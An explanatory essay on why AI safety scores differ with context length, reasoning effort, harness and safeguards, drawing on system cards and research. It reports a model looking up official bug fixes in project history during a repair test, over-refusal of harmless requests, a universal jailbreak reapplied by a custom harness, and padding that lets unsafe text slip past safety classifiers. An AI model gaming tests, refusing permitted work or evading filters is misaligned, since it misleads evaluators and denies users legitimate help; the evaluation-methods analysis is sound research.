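# Comparing safety evaluations of frontier AI models that differ in context window and reasoning settings

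## What a safety score measures and which settings shape it

A safety evaluation tests how much harm an AI model could do, tends to do, or will do under pressure from a determined user. Developers run such tests before they release a model, and government institutes and independent researchers run their own. Most attention goes to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude series. An evaluator gives the model a set of questions, harmful requests or long practical tasks, and usually reduces the results to one number, such as the share of harmful requests the model refused or the share of hacking tasks it completed.

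People compare safety scores to judge whether a new model is safer than its predecessor or a competitor's model. But the test conditions often differ. One model may accept five times as much text as the other, or reason at length while the other answers immediately. Part of the gap between their scores then comes from these differences, and the scores alone don't show how much.

### Tokens, windows and reasoning

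Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account at once. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, compares the window to a working memory. The standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the reply itself must all fit into it. Recent Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and older ones have 200,000. Anthropic's interface rejects a request when the input alone is longer than the window.

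A context window sets the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, and a short test item uses only a small fraction of it. If an evaluator sends the same 300-token request to a model with a million-token window and to one with a 200,000-token window, both models receive the same text. The relevant setting is input length, the number of tokens the evaluator sends. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall fall as input length grows, so a refusal in a short chat is weak evidence that the model would refuse the same request at the end of 500,000 tokens of documents. Equal token counts can also represent different amounts of text, because models split text into tokens differently. According to *Claude Context Window*, a guide from the vendor Fast.io, a million tokens hold about 750,000 words on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 555,000 on Claude Opus 4.8.

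A reasoning model also uses tokens to write out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI popularised this approach with o1 in 2024, and Raschka's *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* calls such models a standard part of new releases. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a model may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. These tokens count towards the context window and any output cap, so a model that reaches the cap while still reasoning may return no visible answer. A careless scoring script could record the missing answer as a refusal.

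Two settings control a model's reasoning. Thinking mode determines whether the model writes out its reasoning. It can be always on, always off, chosen by the user, or left to the model to turn on when useful. Reasoning effort, with levels such as low, medium and high, determines how much the model reasons. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, lower effort on Claude models also means fewer calls to outside tools. If an evaluator doesn't choose a setting, the model uses its default, which can change within one model family. Claude Opus 5 defaults to high effort, while its successor, Opus 5.5, defaults to medium.

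Many tests now run a model as an agent, which takes many steps and uses tools, so the results also depend on the software around the model. Evaluators call this software the harness, or scaffold. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory and controls when to retry. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a harness that saves the state of the work and retries failed actions. With this harness, a model may finish a long task that it never completes in a simpler one. A score therefore describes a specific combination of model version, reasoning effort, harness and safeguards more than it describes the model in general.

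### Capability, propensity and safeguards

"Safety score" covers at least three different measurements, and the right settings for one can be wrong for another.

A dangerous-capability test measures what a model can do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, define a capability, roughly, as something the model would usually succeed at if it tried. Their example is a model that knows how to instruct somebody in developing a bioweapon, whether or not it ever does. Evaluators look for the model's best performance, so they give it good tools and a generous budget and remove obstacles. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has run hacking tests on OpenAI models with the cyber-misuse filters switched off to measure the underlying ability. Unless the evaluator counts refusals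 separately, a model that refuses a hacking task looks the same in the results as one that cannot do it.

A propensity test measures what a model tends to do. A model that has bioweapons knowledge but refrains from using it has the capability without the propensity. Evaluators want test conditions close to ordinary use, because a tendency that appears only in a contrived set-up is weak evidence of how the model will behave in deployment. The results are also harder to interpret than capability scores. A higher capability score means more capability, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats both too much and too little of a propensity as possible problems.

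A higher refusal rate can be considered an improvement only if the evaluator has also checked how the model handles harmless requests. For example, Anthropic found that, in tests with its coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more requests it should have accepted.

A safeguard test measures what people can get a model to do. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model. Testers attack these measures, so the score depends on the attacker as much as on the safeguards, and a less thorough attacker would give the same safeguards a better score. OpenAI reports that when the institute's experts tested GPT-5.5, they found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that worked across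 all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and used a custom harness to reapply it at every turn.

The methods for all of these measurements are still unsettled. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the science of evaluating capabilities and propensities as not fully mature, and adds that the worst behaviour an assessment finds is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. Methods for measuring propensity are the least settled. OpenAI's playbook matches harnesses to claims about capability and safeguards but not to claims about propensity, explaining that nobody yet understands well enough how the choice of harness affects propensity.

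### How more reasoning can help and hurt

Letting a model reason for longer may well raise its hacking score, which is a worse result for safety. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Each attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. This is only indirect evidence about longer reasoning, because the experiment varied the total token budget rather than the reasoning-effort setting, and a model can also use a larger budget for more steps or retries. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose with tokens and money, but on a defensive benchmark, the runs that spent more did not necessarily do better.

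More reasoning may also increase refusals of harmful requests, because it gives a model room to consult its rules. OpenAI made that case for its o3 and o4-mini models, which it trained to reason about its safety policies before responding to a doubtful prompt. VentureBeat drew a similar lesson from tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, where reasoning models resisted misuse better. But those tests compared different models, not one model at two settings, so the difference may come from training. However, *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, a 2026 study of reasoning models, found that a model's internal state at the first reasoning token already strongly encodes whether it will refuse, and that this early signal closely matches the final response. If this is right, thousands of further tokens often change little.

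A model's propensities can get worse as effort increases. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol software bugs to repair and changed only the effort setting. The history of the project files happened to contain the official fix. The model read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. Raising the effort setting can make a model better at hacking, more likely to refuse a stranger's harmful request and more likely to look up the answer, so whether it counts as "safer" depends on which of these the test measures.

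### Separating the model from the setting

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write s(A, a) for the score of model A at setting a, where "setting" covers everything except the model: effort, input length, harness, token budget and safeguards. A mismatched comparison sets s(A, a) against s(B, b). Adding and subtracting s(B, a), the score of model B at A's setting, splits the gap in two:

s(A, a) − s(B, b) = [s(A, a) − s(B, a)] + [s(B, a) − s(B, b)]

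The first bracket compares two models at one setting, and the second compares model B with itself at two settings.

A difference in reasoning effort can make one model look safer than another that would outscore it at the same setting. In an invented example, model A behaves safely on 96% of items at high effort, while model B does so on 93% at low effort and 97% at high effort. Comparing A at high effort with B at low effort gives A a 3-point lead, which comes entirely from the effort setting. Raising B's effort adds 4 points to its score, making B 1 point safer than A when both run at high effort.

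The split can also run through the other missing score, A at low effort. Say that this is 90%:

| | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 96% |
| Model B | 93% | 97% |

Now the difference between the models accounts for 90 − 93 = −3 points and the setting for 96 − 90 = +6. The total is still 3, but the split has changed because extra effort helps A by 6 points and B by only 4. The two routes agree when effort helps both models equally. When it helps them unequally enough, the ranking can flip. If A had scored 94% at low effort, A would be the safer model at low effort and B at high effort, so which model is safer would depend on the setting.

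Published comparisons often lack the extra run. McFadyen and colleagues observe that evaluators seldom use similar enough set-ups across model generations, which makes it hard to separate differences between models from differences in tools and protocol. For a controlled comparison, OpenAI advises keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and using a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses.

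Sometimes, however, the run is impossible because model B does not have setting a. Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that thinking stays on at every effort level on Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and that trying to disable it returns an error. An evaluator who has an older model's score with reasoning off therefore cannot produce a matching score for either model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists effort levels from low to max, with no "none".

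When model B can't run at model A's reasoning setting, the evaluator can sometimes run model A at model B's setting instead. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 does no reasoning by default, while earlier models default to medium effort and do not support "none". Testing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 at their defaults therefore compares no reasoning with a moderate amount. GPT-5 can't run without reasoning, but GPT-5.1 can run at medium effort, which lets the evaluator separate the effect of the setting from the difference between the models. If one model never reasons and the other always does, neither can run at the other's setting, and the evaluator can measure only the total gap.

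A smaller context window causes the same problem. If A was tested on inputs of 600,000 tokens and B's window ends at 200,000, B cannot be scored at that length. The evaluator can shorten the text or summarise it with software, but B then answers a different test item from A.

Even a setting with the same name on both models may work differently on each. Anthropic describes effort as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget, and warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Sonnet 5. An evaluator who runs both at "high" can get a value for s(B, a), but must still decide whether to match the models by effort label, tokens used or cost.

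## What developers' documents say about windows, reasoning modes and test settings

An evaluator can run two models at the same setting only if both developers offer it. Developers publish each model's exact limits and options in documentation for programmers. They describe their safety tests in a system card, a long report released with the model, but are less exact there about the settings their testers chose. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a card in September 2026 that described the main tests of harmful requests without naming the reasoning effort.

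### Limits and defaults

The table lists recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Claude figures come from Anthropic's *Models overview* and, for Fable 5.1, from *Claude Fable 5.1*. GPT-6 Astra's context window and output limit come from OpenAI's page on that model, and the other OpenAI settings come from OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6*. A dash marks a detail missing from that guide.

| Model | Released | Context window (tokens) | Output limit (tokens) | Reasoning | Default effort |
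|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov. 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Always on | High |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | By Nov. 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Always on | Medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | By Nov. 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Partly optional | High |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Sept. 2026 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Always on | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sept. 2026 | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | Always on, low to max | — |
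| GPT-6.1 Sol | By Nov. 2026 | — | — | Always on, low to max | Medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | By Nov. 2026 | — | — | Optional, none to max | Medium |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's top models now have context windows of nearly the same size. GPT-6 Astra's window is 5% larger than Fable 5.2's, but OpenAI caps the input at 922,000 tokens, which is the window minus the 128,000 tokens it allows for output. A 950,000-token document would therefore fit in Fable 5.2's window but exceed GPT-6 Astra's input limit. Older Claude models differ in output limit as well as window. Haiku 4.5 can write 64,000 tokens and Opus 4 only 32,000, which leaves much less room for long reasoning.

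Default effort varies more: it is high on Fable 5.2 and medium on GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark. It specifies that both ran at max effort, so a reader who wants to repeat the comparison knows which setting to use.

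### Turning reasoning off

Anthropic lets programmers look up each model's options automatically, including whether it accepts the setting that disables thinking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects that setting but accepts "between_tools", which turns off only the thinking at the start. A label such as "thinking off" is therefore too imprecise for this model, which may still reason between tool calls. Anthropic warns that the lookup also returns "true" for models that don't support thinking at all, and that the interface may still reject the setting at some effort levels.

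GPT-6 Sol accepts a reasoning effort of "none", but OpenAI removed that option in GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI advises programmers who used "none" to switch to "low" when they move to GPT-6.1 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. The advice is sensible for keeping an application running, but an evaluator who follows it changes the model and the setting at once.

The choice of programming interface can also fix the reasoning setting. OpenAI offers two interfaces, Chat Completions and Responses. GPT-6 Sol can call functions through Chat Completions only with reasoning off, and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot call tools through it at all. An agent test built on Chat Completions would therefore run GPT-6 Sol without reasoning, but it would have to move to Responses for GPT-6.1 Sol, which would introduce reasoning. Some or all of any difference between the two models' scores might come from that move.

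OpenAI tells programmers to remove the temperature parameter, which adjusts how random a model's word choices are, from any request with a reasoning effort above "none". Evaluators who used to set temperature to zero for steadier results have to repeat the test and average instead. GPT-6 models also let an application change the effort partway through a conversation, so one effort label may not describe a whole multi-turn test.

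### Anthropic's rule for pooling thinking modes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, includes a test with single harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages. The harmless response rate is the share of requests where the model's answer did not help with the harm. Anthropic combines results with thinking on and off into one figure for models that offer both modes. If thinking is the only option, as with Fable 5.1, the figure covers only that mode.

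This rule can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, model A scores 98 with thinking and 94 without, and model B always thinks and scores 97:

| | Thinking on | Thinking off | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Model B | 97 | Not available | 97 |

With equal weights, A's reported score is 96, so B leads by a point in the published table even though A leads by a point in the only mode the two models share. The ranking also depends on the weights, which Anthropic does not specify when it states the rule. If thinking results have weight w, A's reported score is 98w + 94(1 − w), or 94 + 4w, and A overtakes B only when w is above 0.75.

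The case for pooling is reasonable, since users of model A get answers in both modes and an average tells them something about the product as people use it, particularly if the weights follow actual use. But a buyer who intends to keep thinking mode on would choose the wrong model from this table. Publishing the two modes in separate columns would serve both groups.

The published results allow a rough check on how much the rule could matter. Anthropic tested each model through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt (a set of standing instructions), and again with the system prompt used on claude.ai, its consumer service.

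| Harmless response rate | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

Anthropic's model comparison marks thinking as "always on" for Fable 5.1 but not for Opus 5, which suggests that the Opus 5 figures combine results with thinking on and off. The estimates here assume that they do, with equal weights. On the API, Opus 5 leads by 1.67 points, and it would lose that lead with thinking on only if thinking lowered its harmless response rate by 3.34 points, twice the gap. That would be a large effect, since the four models in the table span only 2.27 points, so Opus 5 would probably still lead. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 leads by 0.99 points, and Opus 5 would draw level if thinking raised its rate by 1.98 points. This is more plausible, and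 the published figures cannot rule it out.

The rates show directly that the system prompt changed the models' ranking. Fable 5.1 has the lowest rate of the four on the API but is within a hundredth of a point of the highest on claude.ai. Its rate rose by 4.86 points on claude.ai, while that of Opus 5 rose by only 2.20, which put Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the prompt. The API ranking is more relevant to a company that builds its own product without such instructions, and the claude.ai ranking is more relevant to somebody choosing a model there.

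The API gap also depends on what the graders count as a failure. Most of the gap comes from requests about illegal drugs. In one case, Fable 5.1 declined to name an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic says it deliberately grades this test conservatively to catch more kinds of failure. A grader who accepted harm-reduction advice would find a smaller difference between the models.

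"Thinking on" doesn't specify the effort level. Anthropic introduces these tests by stating the thinking mode and system prompt but not the effort level, and it refers readers to its earlier *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 for most of the method. High effort is a reasonable guess because it is Fable 5.1's default.

Anthropic's latest models, Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reduce the pooling problem. Both always think, so under the September rule each would get a thinking-only score, and the two would be comparable in that respect. There would instead be a mismatch between Opus 5.5 and its predecessor.

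### OpenAI's content-safety and jailbreak tests

The main content-safety test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses conversations that represent hard cases from real use. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and reports the share of responses and actions that its policies allow. It ran the test without system-level safeguards to see how the model behaves unaided. The card doesn't give the reasoning effort in its descriptions of this test or the jailbreak tests, although it reports several alignment results at maximum effort. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels, so a reader can't tell whether the content-safety and alignment tests used the same level.

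The safeguards also vary between tests in the card. OpenAI left its protections for teenagers on when it tested how the model treats users under 18. For conversations about self-harm and violence, it also ran the prompts with "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations. Each choice is sensible for its test, but averaging the scores would mix the model's behaviour with the product's.

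OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak prompts is biased against its earlier models, because attacker models wrote the prompts to break those models. OpenAI then gave the same prompts to GPT-6 Astra and to earlier models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how it made the prompts. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from the selection of the prompts. A model from another company could have the same advantage, because the prompts weren't selected to break it either. To guard against the possibility that Astra had only learned to resist the attackers used in its training, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that had supplied no training data.

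For attacks over several turns, OpenAI counts success more strictly. An attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all of them. For prompt injection, where hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file try to redirect the model, OpenAI instead averages over single queries, and reports a rise from 96.23% to 99.79%. If a model resists each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, it resists all n with probability pⁿ. Over 100 attempts, 96.23% becomes about 2%, and 99.79% becomes about 81%. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failure, and some weaknesses recur. But a gap of under four percentage points per query can separate a model that almost always fails at least once from one that usually resists every attempt. Comparing two robustness scores is therefore of little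 use unless the attackers had the same number of attempts.

OpenAI does not say how long the conversations in these tests are, and Anthropic does not say how long its single requests are. Cost may be one reason evaluators seldom fill a large window. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million input tokens, a thousand requests of 300 tokens cost $2.40 and a thousand requests of 900,000 tokens cost $7,200, excluding output.

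### Budgets and graders in hacking tests

Anthropic discloses more about its tests of hacking ability. For ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks, Anthropic switched off all safeguards and used the benchmark's own harness, which is the same for every model. It warns that the results may not match public leaderboards, where models may run with their usual protections.

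Anthropic reports results on ExploitGym, a set of 869 real vulnerabilities, under time limits of two and six hours. A time limit is easy to understand, but it doesn't fix the number of tokens. According to CIOL's *Anthropic Upgrades Claude Fable and Mythos Models With Faster Coding, Lower Costs*, Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 generate output up to 30% faster than the 5.1 versions. The newer models could therefore write up to 30% more in two hours, so part of any improvement might come from speed. A time limit may be a fair way to test how much damage an attacker can do in a few hours, but it is a less fair way to measure skill.

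The grader on ExploitGym changes between models too. A model has to exploit the particular flaw it was given, and another copy of the same model judges whether it did. Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 are therefore scored by different judges, and a more lenient judge would raise its own model's score. Using the same judge for both models would remove this difference.

Anthropic handled its automated jailbreak test better. An attacker model gets 400 calls to the model under test, learns which requests the safeguards block, and can go back and try another approach. After changing the tasks and the grading, Anthropic reran the test on four models, with eight runs each, instead of comparing new results with old ones. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5. Another test in the same card measures how many harmful cyber requests the safety filters catch. Each model has its own deployed filters in that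 test, so it compares whole products, and a better result may come entirely from the filters.

### The tested version and the released one

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to the public and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while Mythos is for approved organisations. Anthropic tests Mythos to measure underlying ability and Fable to measure what the public gets, and it notes which one each test used. A hacking score for Mythos 5.1 is therefore evidence about what Fable 5.1 might do if its safeguards failed, but poor evidence about what an ordinary user can get from Fable.

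Outside testers may also evaluate a version that differs from the released one. The blogger thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR, which evaluates how well AI models can work autonomously, tested an early version of the 5.2 model that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Testing the stronger version is a cautious way to judge what Anthropic has built, but the results would overstate the released model's ability in a comparison with a competitor's finished product.

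When Fable 5.2's cyber safeguards intervene, the older Opus 4.8 answers some requests in its place. *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (Mynavi News, 2026) describes how this affected a comparison that OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 on 17 November. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, after excluding nine tasks on which Fable 5.2 had switched to a substitute. The exclusion keeps the substitute's work from counting as Fable's, but the two scores may cover different tasks unless OpenAI dropped the same nine for its own model.

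OpenAI's models can also behave differently depending on the user. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. According to thezvi's account of the system card, OpenAI adjusted the refusal boundaries of both models with GPT-6.2 after it saw their jailbreak resistance worsen.

Developers also change these documents after release. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra card several times in September 2026. On 22 September it replaced the results on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had run the earlier ones with a faulty configuration. Anyone quoting the card should therefore give the version's date.

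When a developer prints a competitor's score next to its own, the two scores can come from different harnesses, effort levels and safeguards. Anthropic says it generally takes other developers' figures from their publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes runs the tests itself.

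## Experiments that vary the length of the input

Researchers have added text to the items of an existing benchmark, leaving the model and the task unchanged, to find out whether a model that refuses a short harmful request would still refuse it after 100,000 tokens of documents. The content and position of the added text both affect the results.

### Harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

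Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, started from AgentHarm, a benchmark in which an agent uses simulated tools to carry out harmful tasks such as fraud or disinformation. For each of the 44 tasks in its public test set, they used the easiest version, which includes step-by-step instructions and a hint about the first tool, so that failures would be due more to the padding than to the difficulty of the task. They also ran harmless tasks for comparison.

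The researchers tested four kinds of padding, ranging from 1,000 to 200,000 tokens: random tokens, fiction, Wikipedia articles on the topic of the task, and descriptions of other tasks that the agent should ignore. Padding placed before the task imitates a history of earlier work, and padding placed after it imitates a user who makes a request and then pastes in material. A harm score from 0 to 1 measured how much of a harmful task the agent completed, and a second language model judged whether the agent had refused.

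The table gives the results for random padding placed after the task.

| Model | Listed window | Refusals of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | Rose from about 5% to 40% at 200K | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero at 200K |
| GPT-5 | 400K | Stayed very high up to 150K | Not tested beyond 10K |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | Rose suddenly near the model's limit | Fell by 10 points |

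Hadeliya and colleagues give two different figures for Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate at 200,000 tokens. They report about 10% in the abstract, but in the results section they say the rate fell by half, which would put it at about 40%. The rate falls in both accounts, but the size of the fall is uncertain by about 30 percentage points.

The DeepSeek-V3.1 results contain another inconsistency. Hadeliya and colleagues list a 128,000-token window for the model and write that they stopped at each model's limit, yet they describe a result at 200,000 tokens. They converted the random padding to DeepSeek's own tokens, but this doesn't seem to explain the discrepancy, because random strings from OpenAI's vocabulary would probably take more tokens in another model's vocabulary. It is safest to read this as a result near the model's limit, at an unknown length.

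GPT-5's high refusal rate isn't strictly comparable with the others either. GPT-5 often answered a harmful request by proposing a harmless alternative, and the judge used for the other three models missed these refusals, so Hadeliya and colleagues gave GPT-5 a stronger judge with stricter instructions. Using a different judge is reasonable for tracking GPT-5 across input lengths, but it could widen the gap in refusal rates between GPT-5 and the other models.

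An input length, such as 100,000 tokens, does not fully describe a test, because the kind and position of the padding also affected the results. At the same length, GPT-4.1-nano completed most of the harmful work when the padding was fiction, less with Wikipedia articles, less again with random tokens, and least with other tasks. For both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell faster when the padding came after the task.

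Chat models seem steadier than these agents when they receive an openly harmful request inside a long text. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, which also varied reasoning effort. The models responded safely to such requests 100% of the time without added text and 95% of the time at 64,000 tokens, although Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55%.

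### When a lower harm score means a weaker agent

Grok 4 Fast refused less often as padding was added, but it also stopped being able to complete tasks. Its score on harmless tasks dropped sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens and then reached zero. An agent that can't complete a harmless task is unlikely to complete a harmful one, and Grok's harm score collapsed as well. Padding therefore made Grok less safe as measured by refusals and safer as measured by harm scores, but only because the agent no longer worked.

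For GPT-4.1-nano, the published figures allow a rough estimate of how much incapacity contributed. Suppose that the harm score equals the share of tasks the agent doesn't refuse, multiplied by its score on harmless tasks:

- without padding: 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76
- with 200,000 tokens of padding: 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24

The estimated score falls to about a third of its original value, which matches the threefold drop that Hadeliya and colleagues report. Lost ability alone halves the score, and the extra refusals then cut the remainder by 37%, so lost ability accounts for more of the apparent gain in safety. The estimate is crude because agents can earn partial credit before they refuse, and some of the lost ability may be refusals of harmless tasks.

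Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals. GPT-4.1-nano, the only model they tested at 800,000 tokens, refused less often at that length than at 200,000, while its ability kept falling. *Not All Needles Are Found*, a study of four models including Claude Haiku 4.5, documents another kind of refusal unrelated to harm. When the prompt warned the models not to make things up, they became overcautious and declined to report facts that were in the long text.

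Some agents refused only after starting to use their tools, and padding made these delayed refusals relatively more common, especially for Grok 4 Fast. A refusal rate counts them the same as immediate refusals, even though an agent that searches for a victim's details before declining to send the message has already done part of the harmful task.

This affects comparisons between an old model and a new one. If the old model fails at long inputs, its harm score there will be low. A newer model that handles long inputs better could then get a higher harm score even if its tendency to do harm is the same. Running harmless tasks at the same lengths would reveal this difference in ability, but it costs money. Hadeliya and colleagues stopped running GPT-5's harmless tasks at 10,000 tokens partly because of the expense, so their results don't show whether GPT-5 could still do such tasks at 150,000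 tokens.

### What counts as the same length

If an evaluator gives each of these four models 100,000 tokens, the input fills very different shares of their context windows. The last column shows how many tokens each model would need for its window to be as full as DeepSeek's.

| Model | Listed window | Share filled by 100K tokens | Tokens needed to fill 78% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | 78% | 100K |
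| GPT-5 | 400K | 25% | 312K |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | 10% | 780K |
| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | 5% | 1.56M |

Matching inputs by token count can give a different result from matching them by share of the context window. At 100,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4.1-nano both still performed most of the harmless tasks they could do without padding. Matching by share of the window would instead compare DeepSeek-V3.1 at 100,000 tokens with GPT-4.1-nano at about 780,000. GPT-4.1-nano's performance had roughly halved by 200,000 tokens and was lower still at 800,000, so DeepSeek-V3.1 would perform much better in that comparison.

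The percentage of its context window in use is a poor predictor of when a model fails. Grok 4 Fast failed with 5% of its window full, while DeepSeek-V3.1 still worked with most of its window full. Testing models at the same percentage also penalises developers who offer larger windows, because their models must process more text for the same score. This method is useful for checking whether a model works across the whole range its developer advertises. To choose between two models, it is better to compare them on the same amount of text, because a user's contract or code base has the same length whichever model reads it.

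Different models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) measured the number of characters per token for ten models' tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. The most and least efficient tokenizers differed by roughly 20% to 50% for most kinds of text, and by 100% for emojis and strings of digits. Padding that counts as 100,000 tokens on one model could therefore count as 120,000 to 150,000 on another. This hardly matters in a two-million-token window, but in a 128,000-token window, 120,000 tokens would leave little room for the task, and 150,000 wouldn't fit.

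Hadeliya and colleagues drew their random padding from an OpenAI tokenizer and converted the token counts only for DeepSeek, so the lengths for Grok 4 Fast are approximate. An evaluator can avoid this problem by giving every model the same text and reporting each model's own token count. Using the same text also keeps the material constant, which matters because the number of characters per token varies with the kind of text. Roberts and colleagues found that essays have about 25% more characters per token than technical papers.

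### Advertised and effective context length

Developers advertise a model's context window, but its effective context length, the longest input on which it still performs acceptably, may be shorter. The effective length depends on the task and on what the evaluator considers acceptable. A model may not even accept every input that fits its advertised window. GPT-5's listed window was 400,000 tokens, but Hadeliya and colleagues found that it couldn't handle 200,000 tokens of padding in their set-up.

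Tests of ability regularly find that models score much lower on long inputs than on short ones. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the 11 models tested at both 32,000 and 200,000 tokens scored an average of 23.9 points lower at the longer length. GLM 4.6 scored 37.65% at 200,000 tokens, below the 42.67% that the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B scored at 32,000. On *CorpusQA* (2026), which asks questions about whole collections of documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.19 at 128,000 tokens to 50.73 at one million, though it still scored well above the other models tested at that length.

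Later models do better, at least on easier tasks. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tests GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. The models performed well on several basic tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model's effective context can thus be long for finding a sentence but much shorter for reasoning across a document. Safety may require this kind of reasoning, for example when an agent must connect a rule in one file with an action proposed in another.

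Researchers disagree about whether input length itself lowers performance. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on deliberately simple tasks and found that performance declined as inputs grew. Adding one misleading sentence lowered performance further, and adding four lowered it even more. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% even when the models could retrieve everything relevant. Some loss remained when the researchers masked the padding so that the models couldn't attend to it.

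*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) challenges the masking evidence. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, small models answered 96% to 99% of retrieval questions correctly when the filler was visible and 48% to 54% when it was masked. Masking leaves a long gap between the relevant passages that does not occur in training, so the gap may cause the loss. But some visible filler also reduces accuracy. On a different test, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut one small model's accuracy to 36%. The most likely explanation is that odd or competing text causes much of the damage that people attribute to length. Random tokens are therefore a questionable substitute for the documents an agent would read.

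The filters around a model also work less well on long inputs. *LongGuard* (2026) tested 15 safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. As text length rose from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe texts they caught fell by about 50 percentage points on average. Surrounding one unsafe passage with harmless text reduced detection from 76% to 25%. Repeating the passage so that it kept its share of the text reduced detection only from 85% to 68%, which suggests that most of the loss came from dilution of the unsafe content. A comparison of two products on long inputs may therefore partly measure how each company splits up text before filtering it.

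### Prohibitions over many turns

Padding lengthens an input all at once, whereas an agent's context grows turn by turn. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) tested whether agents keep following their rules as the context grows. In 4,416 trials, 12 models worked through a scripted session to repair a web application. At the second turn, the agent read a policy file with three requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five prohibitions, such as not using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long report on the incident, and a program checked the report against the rules.

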